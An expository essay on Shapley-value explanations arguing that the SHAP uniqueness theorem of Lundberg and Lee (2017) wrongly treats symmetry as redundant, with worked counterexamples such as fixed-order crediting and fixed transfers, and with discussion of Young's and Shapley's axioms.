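# Symmetry as an Unstated Premise in the SHAP Uniqueness Theorem

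## Shapley values and the conditions used to justify them

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. It gives each input feature a number, called its attribution, and the attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline prediction. A bank whose model decides how much a customer may borrow could use SHAP to divide that amount among the customer's income, existing debts and number of children. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington published the method in 2017. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) reports that their paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar by October 2025.

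The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula behind SHAP in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members achieve together. Many other formulas also produce attributions with the right total, so Lundberg and Lee needed a reason to prefer Shapley's. They offered a uniqueness theorem, which claims that only Shapley's formula satisfies three properties. They also claimed that symmetry, the condition that features that contribute equally receive equal attributions, follows from one of the three and can be dropped. Symmetry does not follow from that property, and the theorem is false without it. The game theorists whose results they borrowed had kept symmetry as a separate condition.

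### From a prediction to a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players N = {1, …, n} and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players. This number represents what the members of S can achieve without the other players. When the game is used to explain a prediction, the players are the features of one input, and v(S) is the model's output for that input when only the features in S are treated as known. Then v(N) is the prediction, and v(∅), the output when no features are known, is the baseline. Game theorists usually require v(∅) = 0, so van Batenburg subtracts the baseline from every value of v before applying their theorems. This does not change the attributions, because they depend only on differences between values of v.

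The difference that matters most is the marginal contribution of a feature i to a set S that does not contain it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It usually varies with S. Take a model with output x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, and let an unknown feature count as 0. The resulting two-feature game is

v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1, v({1,2}) = 3.

Either feature contributes 1 if it becomes known first and 2 if the other is already known. Crediting each feature with its solo contribution allocates only 2 of the 3 units, and crediting each with its contribution when the other is already known allocates 4. We therefore need a rule for dividing the credit for the interaction. Van Batenburg's counterexample to Lundberg and Lee uses these same four values.

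Setting an unknown feature to 0 is a choice, and often a poor one, since 0 may be a strange value for an income or a blood pressure. Van Batenburg mentions two general approaches, which are to fill the empty slots with fixed values (such as black squares over parts of an image) or to average over the training data. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a short forerunner of the SHAP paper, used expectations, which can be marginal or conditional. The marginal version of v draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features, while the conditional version draws them from their distribution given the known features. The two versions agree when the features are statistically independent.

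The marginal and conditional versions of v can differ greatly when features are correlated. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data x₂ is always a copy of x₁, and both equal 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, both versions give v(∅) = ½ and v({1}) = v({1,2}) = 1. In the marginal version v({2}) = ½, because the model does not use x₂. In the conditional version v({2}) = 1, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1 in the data. Feature 2 therefore contributes nothing in the marginal game and as much as feature 1 in the conditional game. A condition about features that contribute nothing, or about features that contribute equally, will apply to different features depending on which v the analyst chose. Theorems about games cannot be used to make that choice, because they take v as given.

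### The Shapley value

Let the features become known one after another, in some ordering, and credit each with its marginal contribution to the features already known. Whatever the ordering, the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), since each step starts where the previous one ended. The Shapley value is the average of these credits over all orderings, with equal weight on each. For the two-feature game:

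| Ordering | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, then 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In general, write φᵢ(v) for the attribution of feature i in the game v. With n features there are n! orderings, and

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)],

where the sum runs over all orderings and B stands for the set of features that come before i in the ordering at hand. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to "a coalition formed at random". The randomness is of a specific kind: every order of arrival is equally likely.

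Many orderings yield the same marginal contribution, because only the set of earlier features matters and their order does not. If the features in S come before i, they can do so in |S|! orders, and the n − |S| − 1 features after i can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Collecting equal terms gives the subset form:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

with the sum over all sets S that do not contain i. For three features the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single features, and 1/3 for the pair. The Shapley value is therefore not a plain average over subsets, although informal descriptions can make it sound like one. Each size of set gets the same total weight, and the sets of that size share it.

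*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) applies the formula to a voting example with more players. A parliament has 100 seats and needs 51 votes to pass a bill, so v(S) is 1 if the parties in S hold a majority and 0 otherwise. One party has 35 seats and five parties have 13 each. The large party turns a losing group into a winning one only if it arrives third or fourth out of six, which happens in a third of all orderings, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Serrano finds the small parties' values without counting orderings. The shares must total 1, and the five small parties are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 2/3 evenly and get 2/15 each. This shortcut relies on two general conditions, and such conditions can also be used to argue for the formula.

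### Conditions on an attribution rule

An attribution rule assigns a list of attributions φ₁(v), …, φₙ(v) to every game v on the same features. The Shapley value is one of infinitely many such rules. To single it out, game theorists state conditions that a good rule should meet and determine which rules meet all of them.

| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅). | In the two-feature game they total 3. |
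| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). | In the two-feature game v({1}) = v({2}), so both features get the same. |
| Anonymity | Renaming the features only renames the attributions. | If a game yields (2, 1), the game with features 1 and 2 swapped yields (1, 2). |
| Null player | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0. | A third feature that never changes v gets 0. |
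| Additivity | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) for any two games v and w. | If a game is the sum of the games of two decision trees, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two. |
| Strong monotonicity | If each marginal contribution of i in v is at least as large as in w, then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w). | Raise v({1,2}) from 3 to 4, and neither feature's attribution may fall. |

Symmetry and strong monotonicity are easy to confuse because both tie attributions to marginal contributions. Symmetry compares two features within one game, whereas strong monotonicity compares one feature's attributions across two games and does not relate different features to each other. If feature i has the same marginal contributions in v and w, the strong monotonicity inequality holds in both directions, so φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(w). A feature's attribution therefore depends only on its own marginal contributions.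 Serrano calls this weaker requirement marginality.

Whether players are symmetric depends only on v. In another of Serrano's parliaments, two parties have 46 seats each, a third has 5, and three more have one seat each. Any two of the three biggest parties form a majority, and the one-seat parties never make a difference. The party with 5 seats therefore has the same marginal contributions as the parties with 46, and all three get 1/3. Seats affect v only through the majorities they produce, so someone who believes that seats matter in themselves will dislike this answer.

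Anonymity needs a more exact statement. Let π be a permutation of the features, and let πv be the renamed game, in which the set π(S) is worth what S was worth in v. Anonymity requires φⱼ(πv) = φᵢ(v) whenever j = π(i). It implies symmetry, and the proof takes two lines:

Suppose i and j have identical marginal contributions to every set containing neither, and let π swap i and j and fix every other feature. The swap changes no value of v, so πv = v, and anonymity gives φⱼ(v) = φⱼ(πv) = φᵢ(v).

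The converse fails in general. With two features, consider the rule that splits the total evenly when v({1}) = v({2}) and otherwise gives everything to feature 1. It satisfies symmetry and plainly plays favourites. Van Batenburg proves that the gap closes for rules that are strongly monotonic: among those, symmetry and anonymity are equivalent. (His formula for the renamed game is correct when π swaps two features, which is the case his proof relies on, but it assigns the wrong roles when π moves three features in a cycle.)

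The meaning of "symmetry" varies in the literature, and many texts use it for anonymity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, defines a symmetric rule by permutations and says he follows Shapley in this. Serrano, like Lundberg and Lee, uses it to mean equal treatment of features that contribute equally. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, uses the word in both senses within a few pages.

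### Unanimity games

For unanimity games, the attributions follow almost directly from the conditions. The unanimity game on a set T is worth 1 if every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never change the value, so the null player condition gives them 0. Features inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts, and efficiency makes each amount 1/|T|.

Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with weights that may be negative. Write u₁, u₂ and u₁₂ for the unanimity games on {1}, {2} and {1,2}. The two-feature game is u₁ + u₂ + u₁₂, because each feature adds 1 on its own and the pair adds 1 more. The Shapley value gives each feature all of its own game and half of u₁₂, for a total of 1.5. Efficiency and the null player condition already determine how u₁ and u₂ are divided, so only the even split of u₁₂ needs symmetry. Young notes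 that, for games of any size, the Shapley value of feature i is the sum of c(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain i, where c(T) is the weight on the unanimity game on T.

### Two theorems that single out the Shapley value

Shapley's theorem of 1953 states that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null player condition and additivity. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, Shapley himself used only three axioms: additivity (under the name of linearity), anonymity (under the name of symmetry), and a stronger form of efficiency. The stronger form requires the members of a set T to share exactly v(T) whenever the players outside T make no difference to any coalition. This implies the null player condition. If i is a null player, the requirement applies both to the full set N and to N without i, and the two sets are worth the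 same, so i receives nothing.

Critics find additivity the hardest condition to defend. It makes calculation easy, but Serrano ranks it lowest of the four in normative content, as a mathematical convenience with little bearing on fairness. In *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, H. Peyton Young (1985) did without it, proving that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. He argued for strong monotonicity from problems in which the game itself changes, such as the allocation of shared costs. If a player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the player should not receive less. A data scientist who retrains a model and compares the old attributions with the new ones has a similar reason to want this condition.

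Shapley assumes additivity, and none of his conditions involves marginal contributions, except possibly the null player condition. The resulting rule is nevertheless an average of marginal contributions. Young instead assumes a condition on marginal contributions and derives additivity. Both theorems assume efficiency and symmetry.

Each theorem is about rules for a whole class of games. This matters because the conditions constrain a single game very little on its own. If no two features contribute alike and none is null, they require only that the attributions add up to the correct total. Any further constraints come from comparing the game with others. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that Shapley's conditions fix the value of a given game even if they hold only for its subgames (the games played by subsets of its players) and for the sums and differences of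 these.

Game theorists knew how much Young's result depends on symmetry. Young wrote in 1982 that he had deduced additivity by "taking full advantage of efficiency and symmetry". Hart observed in 1990 that the proof uses symmetry "in an essential way", and suggested dropping it to characterize other rules that depend only on marginal contributions. Lundberg and Lee also stated the theorem correctly in a 2016 paper. They listed efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, credited Young with proving that only the Shapley value satisfies all three, and warned that breaking any of them could lead to confusing results. Their SHAP paper a year later did not list symmetry.

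## The 2017 SHAP theorem and its claim that symmetry is redundant

In the SHAP paper, *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) again gave three conditions. They kept two of their 2016 conditions under new names, added one about absent features, and argued that symmetry followed from the other conditions.

| Condition in 2016 | Condition in 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|
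| Efficiency | Local accuracy | New name |
| Monotonicity | Consistency | New name |
| Symmetry | None | Lundberg and Lee consider it redundant |
| None | Missingness | New condition on absent features |

Missingness does not replace symmetry because it does not affect how two present features share credit. The 2017 theorem therefore needs a proof that the other properties imply symmetry.

### The three properties and Theorem 1

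Lundberg and Lee explain a model f's prediction f(x) for an input x. They represent x by a simplified input x′, a list of M zeros and ones in which 1 means that a feature is present. Other lists, written z′, have different features switched on. A mapping hₓ turns each z′ into an input that the model can process, for example by replacing the features that are off with baseline values. The model's output is fₓ(z′) = f(hₓ(z′)). This is v(S) from the previous section, where S is the set of features that are on in z′. The notation z′ \ i means z′ with feature i switched off.

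An additive feature attribution method, in their Definition 1, explains f by a simpler model of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M.

They show that six existing methods have this form. These include LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs around a single prediction, and DeepLIFT, which passes attributions backwards through a neural network. Any list of numbers φᵢ yields a g of this form, so only the three properties can narrow the choice.

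**Property 1 (local accuracy):** f(x) = g(x′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢx′ᵢ.

The baseline φ₀ and the attributions must add up to the prediction, but the preprint's version of this property does not specify φ₀. Taken literally, it allows a rule that sets φ₀ = f(x) and gives every feature 0. This rule satisfies all three properties, because the total is correct, absent features get 0, and no attribution ever falls, yet it explains nothing. In the version published at NIPS in December 2017, Lundberg and Lee ruled this out by setting φ₀ = f(hₓ(0)), the output with every feature off, but they did not restore symmetry.

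**Property 2 (missingness):** if x′ᵢ = 0, then φᵢ = 0.

Under missingness, an absent feature receives zero attribution, so a blood test that nobody carried out gets no credit for the diagnosis. This condition is weaker than the null player condition, which covers features that are present but never change the output. If every feature is present, missingness has no effect.

**Property 3 (consistency):** if two models f and f′ satisfy

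f′ₓ(z′) − f′ₓ(z′ \ i) ≥ fₓ(z′) − fₓ(z′ \ i) for all z′ in {0,1}^M,

then φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x).

Suppose a bank retrains its loan model, and for one customer, income now adds at least as much to the loan as before, whichever other features are known. Property 3 requires that income's attribution for that customer not fall. The inequality compares two models at one input x and for one feature i. This property is Young's strong monotonicity, written in notation for models.

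According to Theorem 1, only one explanation model of the form in Definition 1 satisfies Properties 1 to 3, and its attributions are

φᵢ(f, x) = Σ [|z′|! (M − |z′| − 1)! / M!] · [fₓ(z′) − fₓ(z′ \ i)],

where |z′| is the number of features on in z′ and the sum runs over all z′ whose features are all present in x.

The printed formula contains an error unrelated to symmetry. It uses the weights for sets that do not contain i, but the differences it multiplies by them are nonzero only for sets that contain i. If every feature is present, the last term includes the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Van Batenburg gives an example with two present features and one absent one, where fₓ is 0 for the empty set, 2 for the two present features together, and 1 for every other set. The printed formula gives each present feature ½, for a total of 1, although the prediction is 2. His corrected formula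 shifts the weights and counts only the present features. Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, calls the discrepancy a small typo and notes that Lundberg and Lee list it in their errata. With the formula corrected, the Shapley value satisfies all three properties, but so do other attribution methods.

Lundberg and Lee rely on Young's 1985 theorem for uniqueness. They match two of Young's three axioms to Properties 1 and 3, and describe the remaining one, symmetry, as "a final property that we show to be redundant in this setting". Their argument for dropping it is in the supplementary material.

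### The argument that consistency implies symmetry

Fisher and van Batenburg find the error at the same place in the supplement. Fisher puts it in line 9 of the proof, which he thinks follows only if the names of the features cannot affect the explanation. Van Batenburg puts it just before Equation 9, where Lundberg and Lee claim that swapping i and j gives the required result. The steps below reconstruct the argument from these two descriptions, so the supplement may word it differently.

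Suppose that i and j contribute equally in f.

1. Let f′ be a model in which i and j have exchanged roles, so that f′ₓ(S) is the value fₓ had for S with i and j swapped.
2. Since i and j contribute equally, the exchange alters no value, and f′ₓ = fₓ.
3. The marginal contributions of i are the same in both models. Consistency applies in both directions and gives φᵢ(f′, x) = φᵢ(f, x).
4. Feature i now plays the role that j played before, so φᵢ(f′, x) = φⱼ(f, x).
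5. Steps 3 and 4 together give φᵢ(f, x) = φⱼ(f, x), which is symmetry.

Step 4 does not follow from anything before it. Consistency relates the attribution of i in one model to its attribution in another, whereas step 4 relates the attribution of i to that of j. Step 4 needs anonymity, as in the earlier proof that anonymity implies symmetry.

The argument also has a shorter form without a second model: the contributions of i are at least as large as those of j, so φᵢ ≥ φⱼ, and swapping i and j gives φⱼ ≥ φᵢ. The first inequality does not follow, because Property 3 has the same index i on both sides and we cannot replace just one of them with j.

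Consistency does not imply symmetry. Consider a rule that gives feature 1 an attribution of 5 whenever it is present and gives all other features 0, whatever the model. Changing the model never lowers an attribution, so the rule satisfies consistency. It also satisfies missingness. Yet in the two-feature game of the previous section, it gives 5 and 0 to features that contribute equally.

That rule violates local accuracy, but adding local accuracy as a requirement still does not guarantee symmetry. Local accuracy is the only one of the three properties that connects the attributions of different features, and it constrains only their total. In the two-feature game, it requires only that φ₁ + φ₂ = 3. Van Batenburg's counterexample, which satisfies all three properties for every model, divides the 3 into 2 and 1.

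Absent features cause a separate problem. Lundberg and Lee do not specify in the supplement whether symmetry applies to them. Van Batenburg first reads it as applying to all features, in line with the wording of consistency, and finds a contradiction. Let feature 1 be present and feature 2 absent, with fₓ(∅) = 0, fₓ({1}) = fₓ({2}) = 1 and fₓ({1,2}) = 2. Missingness gives feature 2 an attribution of 0. The features contribute equally, so symmetry also gives feature 1 an attribution of 0, but local accuracy requires 1.

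On this reading, no rule can satisfy symmetry together with local accuracy and missingness. Some rules satisfy Properties 1 to 3, so those properties cannot imply symmetry. It makes sense to apply symmetry only to present features, as van Batenburg does in his corrected theorem. The redundancy claim is then coherent but still false.

The error got past peer review. In the conference's published reviews of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), none of the three reviewers mentions symmetry or the claim that it is redundant. One reviewer read the supplement closely, found an error in an algorithm for explaining maximum functions, gave a numerical counterexample, and judged the proof of another theorem incomplete and hastily written. Another called the paper technically sound, with detailed proofs.

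### Repairing the proof with anonymity

The words "in this setting" suggest that Lundberg and Lee thought symmetry holds automatically when explaining models. The best candidate for a reason is anonymity. The order of the columns in a data table is usually arbitrary, so an attribution method whose results changed when someone moved a column would seem defective. If we accept anonymity, step 4 is valid, symmetry follows, and Young's theorem applies, so Theorem 1 is true once we correct its formula.

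I think the point about columns supports only the requirement that a feature's attribution move with the feature when its column moves. A rule that always credits income before debt meets this requirement if it identifies the two by name rather than by column. Anonymity also requires that if income and debt exchange roles in fₓ, they exchange attributions, even though one is still income and the other is still debt.

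Fisher points out that feature names are irrelevant if we know nothing about the features, but matter once an explanation draws on outside knowledge, such as the fact that doctors almost always examine an arm before they X-ray it. Nothing in Definition 1 or Properties 1 to 3 forbids using such knowledge.

For rules that satisfy consistency, anonymity is equivalent to symmetry, although Fisher describes it as stronger. Adding anonymity to Properties 1 to 3 therefore assumes exactly as much as adding symmetry.

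### Repairing the proof with a stronger consistency condition

The shorter form of the argument needs a version of consistency that can compare different features. In the notation of games, such a condition would read as follows. Take two games v and w and two features i and j, and suppose that for every set S containing neither,

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ w(S ∪ {j}) − w(S), and

v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ≥ w(S ∪ {i,j}) − w(S ∪ {i}).

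Then φᵢ(v) ≥ φⱼ(w).

The first line compares what i adds in v with what j adds in w when neither is known. The second compares what each adds when the other is known. If i and j are the same feature, the condition reduces to ordinary consistency.

Symmetry follows from setting w = v and letting i and j contribute equally. Both lines then hold with equality, so φᵢ(v) ≥ φⱼ(v). Exchanging i and j gives the reverse inequality, so φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).

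The proof is short because symmetry is a special case of the new condition. Anyone who doubts that features with equal contributions should receive equal attributions has the same reason to doubt a condition that ranks different features by their contributions. The example of the bank's retrained model does not resolve this doubt, because it only justifies comparing income's attribution before and after retraining, not comparing income's attribution with debt's.

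The stronger condition also follows from ordinary consistency and anonymity. Let w* be the game w with i and j swapped. The contributions of i in w* are those of j in w, so consistency gives φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w*), and anonymity gives φᵢ(w*) = φⱼ(w). Symmetry, anonymity and the stronger condition are therefore equivalent for any rule that satisfies consistency.

Research on integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, uses a related condition called symmetric monotonicity. Young had earlier used a principle of that name for sharing costs. Together with linearity, completeness (the counterpart of local accuracy) and a dummy condition for irrelevant inputs, symmetric monotonicity uniquely determines integrated gradients without a separate symmetry axiom. Unlike "consistency", the name makes clear that the condition combines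 symmetry with monotonicity. Property 3, the consistency condition as Lundberg and Lee wrote it, does not include symmetry.

### Conclusions that Lundberg and Lee drew from the theorem

Lundberg and Lee used Theorem 1 to criticise other methods. If only the Shapley value satisfies the three properties, any additive method that yields different attributions must violate at least one of them. They concluded that methods not based on Shapley values violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Without uniqueness this inference fails, and each method has to be checked against the properties separately.

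The verdict on LIME is probably still correct. LIME fits a weighted regression, and with its usual weights the fitted model need not match the prediction exactly. We can show a violation of local accuracy by adding up the attributions, without a uniqueness theorem.

The case of DeepLIFT depends more heavily on the theorem. Lundberg and Lee observed that DeepLIFT already satisfies local accuracy and missingness, and inferred that only Shapley values could give it consistency as well. This was part of their motivation for Deep SHAP, which combines the Shapley values of a network's components into approximate attributions for the whole network. Crediting the inputs in one fixed order would also satisfy all three properties, so preferring Shapley values requires symmetry or some other reason.

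Their second theorem is in better shape. It gives weights under which a regression like LIME's returns the Shapley values:

(M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|)],

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose |z′| features out of M. In the preprint, Lundberg and Lee had proved this for up to ten features and checked larger cases on thousands of random models. Van Batenburg sets out a full proof. The result concerns how to compute the Shapley value, so it holds whatever reason we have for wanting it. Equal treatment is present here too, since the weights depend on how many features are on and never on which ones.

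Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgement. They told participants recruited online about a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has a fever or a cough but not both, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. The participants divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In this task and another about sharing prize money, Lundberg and Lee found that the participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods. One conference reviewer objected that they had chosen examples that favour SHAP.

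The sickness example tests symmetry more than consistency. If fever becomes known first, it gets 5 and cough gets −3, and in the other order the values are swapped. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives each symptom 1. Local accuracy and symmetry are enough to determine that answer without comparing models, and the participants had no information about the two symptoms that could have justified a different split.

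## Rules that satisfy all three properties and are not the Shapley value

A rule that always credits features in one fixed order satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency for every model, and Fisher and van Batenburg both use such a rule to refute Theorem 1. In the sickness example, crediting fever before cough gives fever 5 and cough −3, which is not how the participants in Lundberg and Lee's study divided the score. Many other rules also satisfy the three properties, including some that give credit to features the model does not use and some that are not averages over orderings.

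### Crediting features in one fixed order

Choose an ordering of the features and use it for every model. Let the features become known in that order, and credit each with its marginal contribution to the features before it. If the order is 1, 2, …, n, then

φᵢ(v) = v({1, …, i}) − v({1, …, i − 1}).

The Shapley value averages these credits over all orderings, whereas this rule uses the credits from only one. In the two-feature game, where v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 3, the order "2, then 1" gives feature 2 a credit of 1 and feature 1 the remaining 2. The two features contribute equally but receive different credits, so the rule violates symmetry.

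Local accuracy holds because all but two terms cancel when we add up the attributions:

[v({1}) − v(∅)] + [v({1,2}) − v({1})] + … + [v(N) − v({1, …, n − 1})] = v(N) − v(∅).

Missingness holds by construction, because the rule orders only the features present in the input and gives the absent ones 0. The sum still ends at the value of the set of present features, which is the prediction.

The rule satisfies consistency because feature i's attribution is its marginal contribution to one set of features, and that set is the same in every model. If all of i's marginal contributions are at least as large in a second model, this one is too, so the attribution cannot fall.

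That argument fails if the order depends on the model. For example, a rule for two features might put the one with the larger solo value last. In a game with v({1}) = 2, v({2}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 10, feature 1 comes last and gets 10 − 1 = 9. In a game with w({1}) = 2, w({2}) = 3 and w({1,2}) = 12, feature 1 comes first and gets 2. Its marginal contributions are 2 and 9 in both games, so the rule violates Property 3. The order may still depend on the input, because Property 3 only compares models at the same input.

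In Fisher's made-up example, an analyst estimates the probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19 from three features: the worker has no dry cough, has a fever and has tested positive on a nasal swab. The estimate starts at 0.10. If the analyst learns the facts in the order cough, fever, swab, the estimate moves to 0.05, then 0.15, then 0.98. If the order is swab, fever, cough, it moves to 0.96, then 0.99, then 0.98.

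| Rule | No cough | Fever | Positive swab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, fever, swab | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Swab, fever, cough | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Shapley value (rounded) | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

All three rows come from rules that satisfy Properties 1 to 3. The fever's credit ranges from 0.03 to 0.10, and nothing in the properties favours one figure over another. (Fisher also proves that averaging over orderings with any fixed weights preserves the properties.)

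Lundberg and Lee illustrate SHAP with a diagram of a single ordering, in which the expected prediction moves from the baseline to the final output as features become known one at a time. They explain that SHAP averages over all orderings because the order matters when the model is non-linear or the features are dependent. But the credits in the diagram already satisfy their three properties, so the averaging needs further justification.

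### How Young's proof uses symmetry

Young proved his theorem in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* by induction on the number of unanimity games needed to build v. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya later adapted this strategy to games whose players come in groups. The only part of strong monotonicity the proof uses is marginality, which means that a feature's attribution depends only on its own marginal contributions.

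The two-feature game, u₁ + u₂ + u₁₂, shows how the proof works. The term u₂ does not affect feature 1's contributions, so feature 1 gets the same in u₁ + u₁₂ as in the full game. In u₁ + u₁₂, feature 2's contributions come only from u₁₂, so it gets the same as in u₁₂ alone, which is ½ by symmetry. The total of u₁ + u₁₂ is 2, so efficiency leaves 1.5 for feature 1. The same argument with the features exchanged gives 1.5 for feature 2.

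Without symmetry, a rule may split u₁₂ by giving *a* to feature 1 and 1 − *a* to feature 2. The same steps then give the features 1 + *a* and 2 − *a* in the full game. The order "2, then 1" corresponds to *a* = 1 and gives (2, 1).

For the general proof, take a rule φ that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, and a game v with v(∅) = 0.

1. If v has no terms, it is the zero game. All features contribute equally, so symmetry gives them equal amounts. These add up to 0 by efficiency, so each feature gets 0.
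2. Suppose φ agrees with the Shapley value on all games with at most k terms, and let v have k + 1 terms. Each term is a multiple of the unanimity game on some set. Let R be the set of features that belong to all of these sets.
3. If feature i is not in R, delete every term whose set lacks i. This does not change i's marginal contributions, so it does not change φᵢ or i's Shapley value. At most k terms remain, so φᵢ equals the Shapley value.
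4. Every term is worth nothing until all of R is present, so the features in R contribute equally. By symmetry they get equal amounts. Step 3 has already settled what the other features get, and efficiency determines the total left for R. The Shapley value splits the same total equally, so the two agree.

Symmetry appears in steps 1 and 4. In step 4 it matters only if R contains at least two features, because efficiency alone determines the attribution of a single feature.

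Pintér (2015), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, proves the theorem differently. He changes the game in steps, each of which keeps one player's contributions fixed, until all players contribute equally. In one of his examples, v is 0 for single players, 3 for {1,2}, 1 for {1,3}, 2 for {2,3} and 3 for all three. He first raises v({1,3}) to 2 and v(N) to 4, which preserves player 2's contributions and makes players 1 and 2 contribute equally. He then lowers v({1,2}) to 2 and v(N) to 3, which preserves player 3's contributions and makes all three players contribute equally.

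Each player gets 1 in the last game. Player 3 therefore gets 1 in the middle game, players 1 and 2 share the remaining 3 equally, and player 2 gets 1.5 in the original game. This proof needs symmetry at every stage. Young's proof needs it in only two steps, so it is more useful for seeing what happens when we drop symmetry.

### Fixed transfers between features

Without symmetry, efficiency requires only that the attributions in the zero game add up to 0. They could be +1 for feature 1 and −1 for feature 2. We can build a rule with this feature by adding the same amounts to the Shapley values in every game:

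φᵢ(v) = Shapley value of i + bᵢ, where b₁ + … + bₙ = 0.

In the two-feature game this gives (1.5 + 1, 1.5 − 1) = (2.5, 0.5). The total is correct because the transfers cancel. Consistency holds because the two attributions it compares include the same constant. If some features are absent, we preserve missingness by setting their transfers to 0, and we choose transfers for the present features that add up to 0.

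The result makes no sense as an explanation. Suppose a bank's model offers every customer the same loan. With the transfers above, income gets +1 and debt gets −1, although the model uses neither. Missingness does not rule this out, because both features are present. The null player condition would rule it out, but Theorem 1 does not include that condition.

*Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (Khmelnitskaya, 1999) gives another example of this kind. The rule credits players for their contributions in a fixed order, then gives one chosen player an extra (n − 1)/n and takes 1/n from each of the others. It is efficient and monotonic, and each player's share depends only on that player's contributions, but players who contribute nothing do not get 0.

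The gap in step 1 allows only fixed transfers. Given any rule that satisfies the three properties, we can subtract from each feature's attribution the amount that the rule gives that feature in the zero game. The totals remain correct because the subtracted amounts add up to 0, and the new rule is still consistent because they are constants. A feature that never changes v has the same contributions as in the zero game, so by consistency it now gets 0. Every rule that satisfies the three properties is therefore the sum of a fixed transfer and a rule that also satisfies the null player condition.

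Theorem 1 still fails even with the null player condition added, because the fixed-order rule already satisfies that condition. Step 4 is the larger source of freedom.

### Unequal splits between two features

For two features, we can find every rule that satisfies efficiency and strong monotonicity. Assume v(∅) = 0 and let

t = v({1}) + v({2}) − v({1,2}).

If we credited each feature with its solo contribution, the total would be too large by t. This excess is positive when the features overlap, for example because they carry some of the same information, and negative when they contribute more together than separately, as in the two-feature game, where t = −1.

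The features must therefore give up t between them. Let H(t) be the part that feature 2 gives up. Feature 1 gives up the rest, t − H(t), and we get

φ₁ = v({1,2}) − v({2}) + H(t),

φ₂ = v({2}) − H(t).

These add up to v({1,2}) for any H, but strong monotonicity requires the slope of H to lie between 0 and 1. Feature 2 contributes v({2}) if it becomes known first and v({2}) − t if it becomes known second. Raising only its second contribution lowers t, and φ₂ must not fall, so H must be non-decreasing. Raising only its first contribution raises t by the same amount, and φ₂ again must not fall, so H(t) must not rise by more than that amount. Feature 1 leads to the same two restrictions, because φ₁ is v({1}) minus t − H(t).

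No other rules exist for two features. By marginality, φ₂ depends only on v({2}) and t, so the difference v({2}) − φ₂ does too. By efficiency, this difference equals t − (v({1}) − φ₁), which depends only on v({1}) and t. We can vary v({1}) and v({2}) independently while holding t fixed, by adjusting v({1,2}). So v({2}) − φ₂ depends only on t, and we can call it H(t).

The table below applies six choices of H to three games. One is the two-feature game. Another, the "either" game, is worth 1 if at least one feature is known, so v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1,2}) = 1 and t = 1. The third is the sum of these two games, with v({1}) = v({2}) = 2, v({1,2}) = 4 and t = 0.

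| H(t) | Rule | Two-feature game | "Either" game | Sum of the games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Order "2, then 1" | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| t | Order "1, then 2" | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| t/2 | Shapley value | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2) |
| t/2 + 1 | Shapley value with a transfer of 1 | (2.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (3, 1) |
| min(t, 0) | Smaller contribution for 1, larger for 2 | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
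| t/2 if t ≥ 0, 3t/4 if t < 0 | Equal split of overlap, unequal split of joint gain | (1.25, 1.75) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2) |

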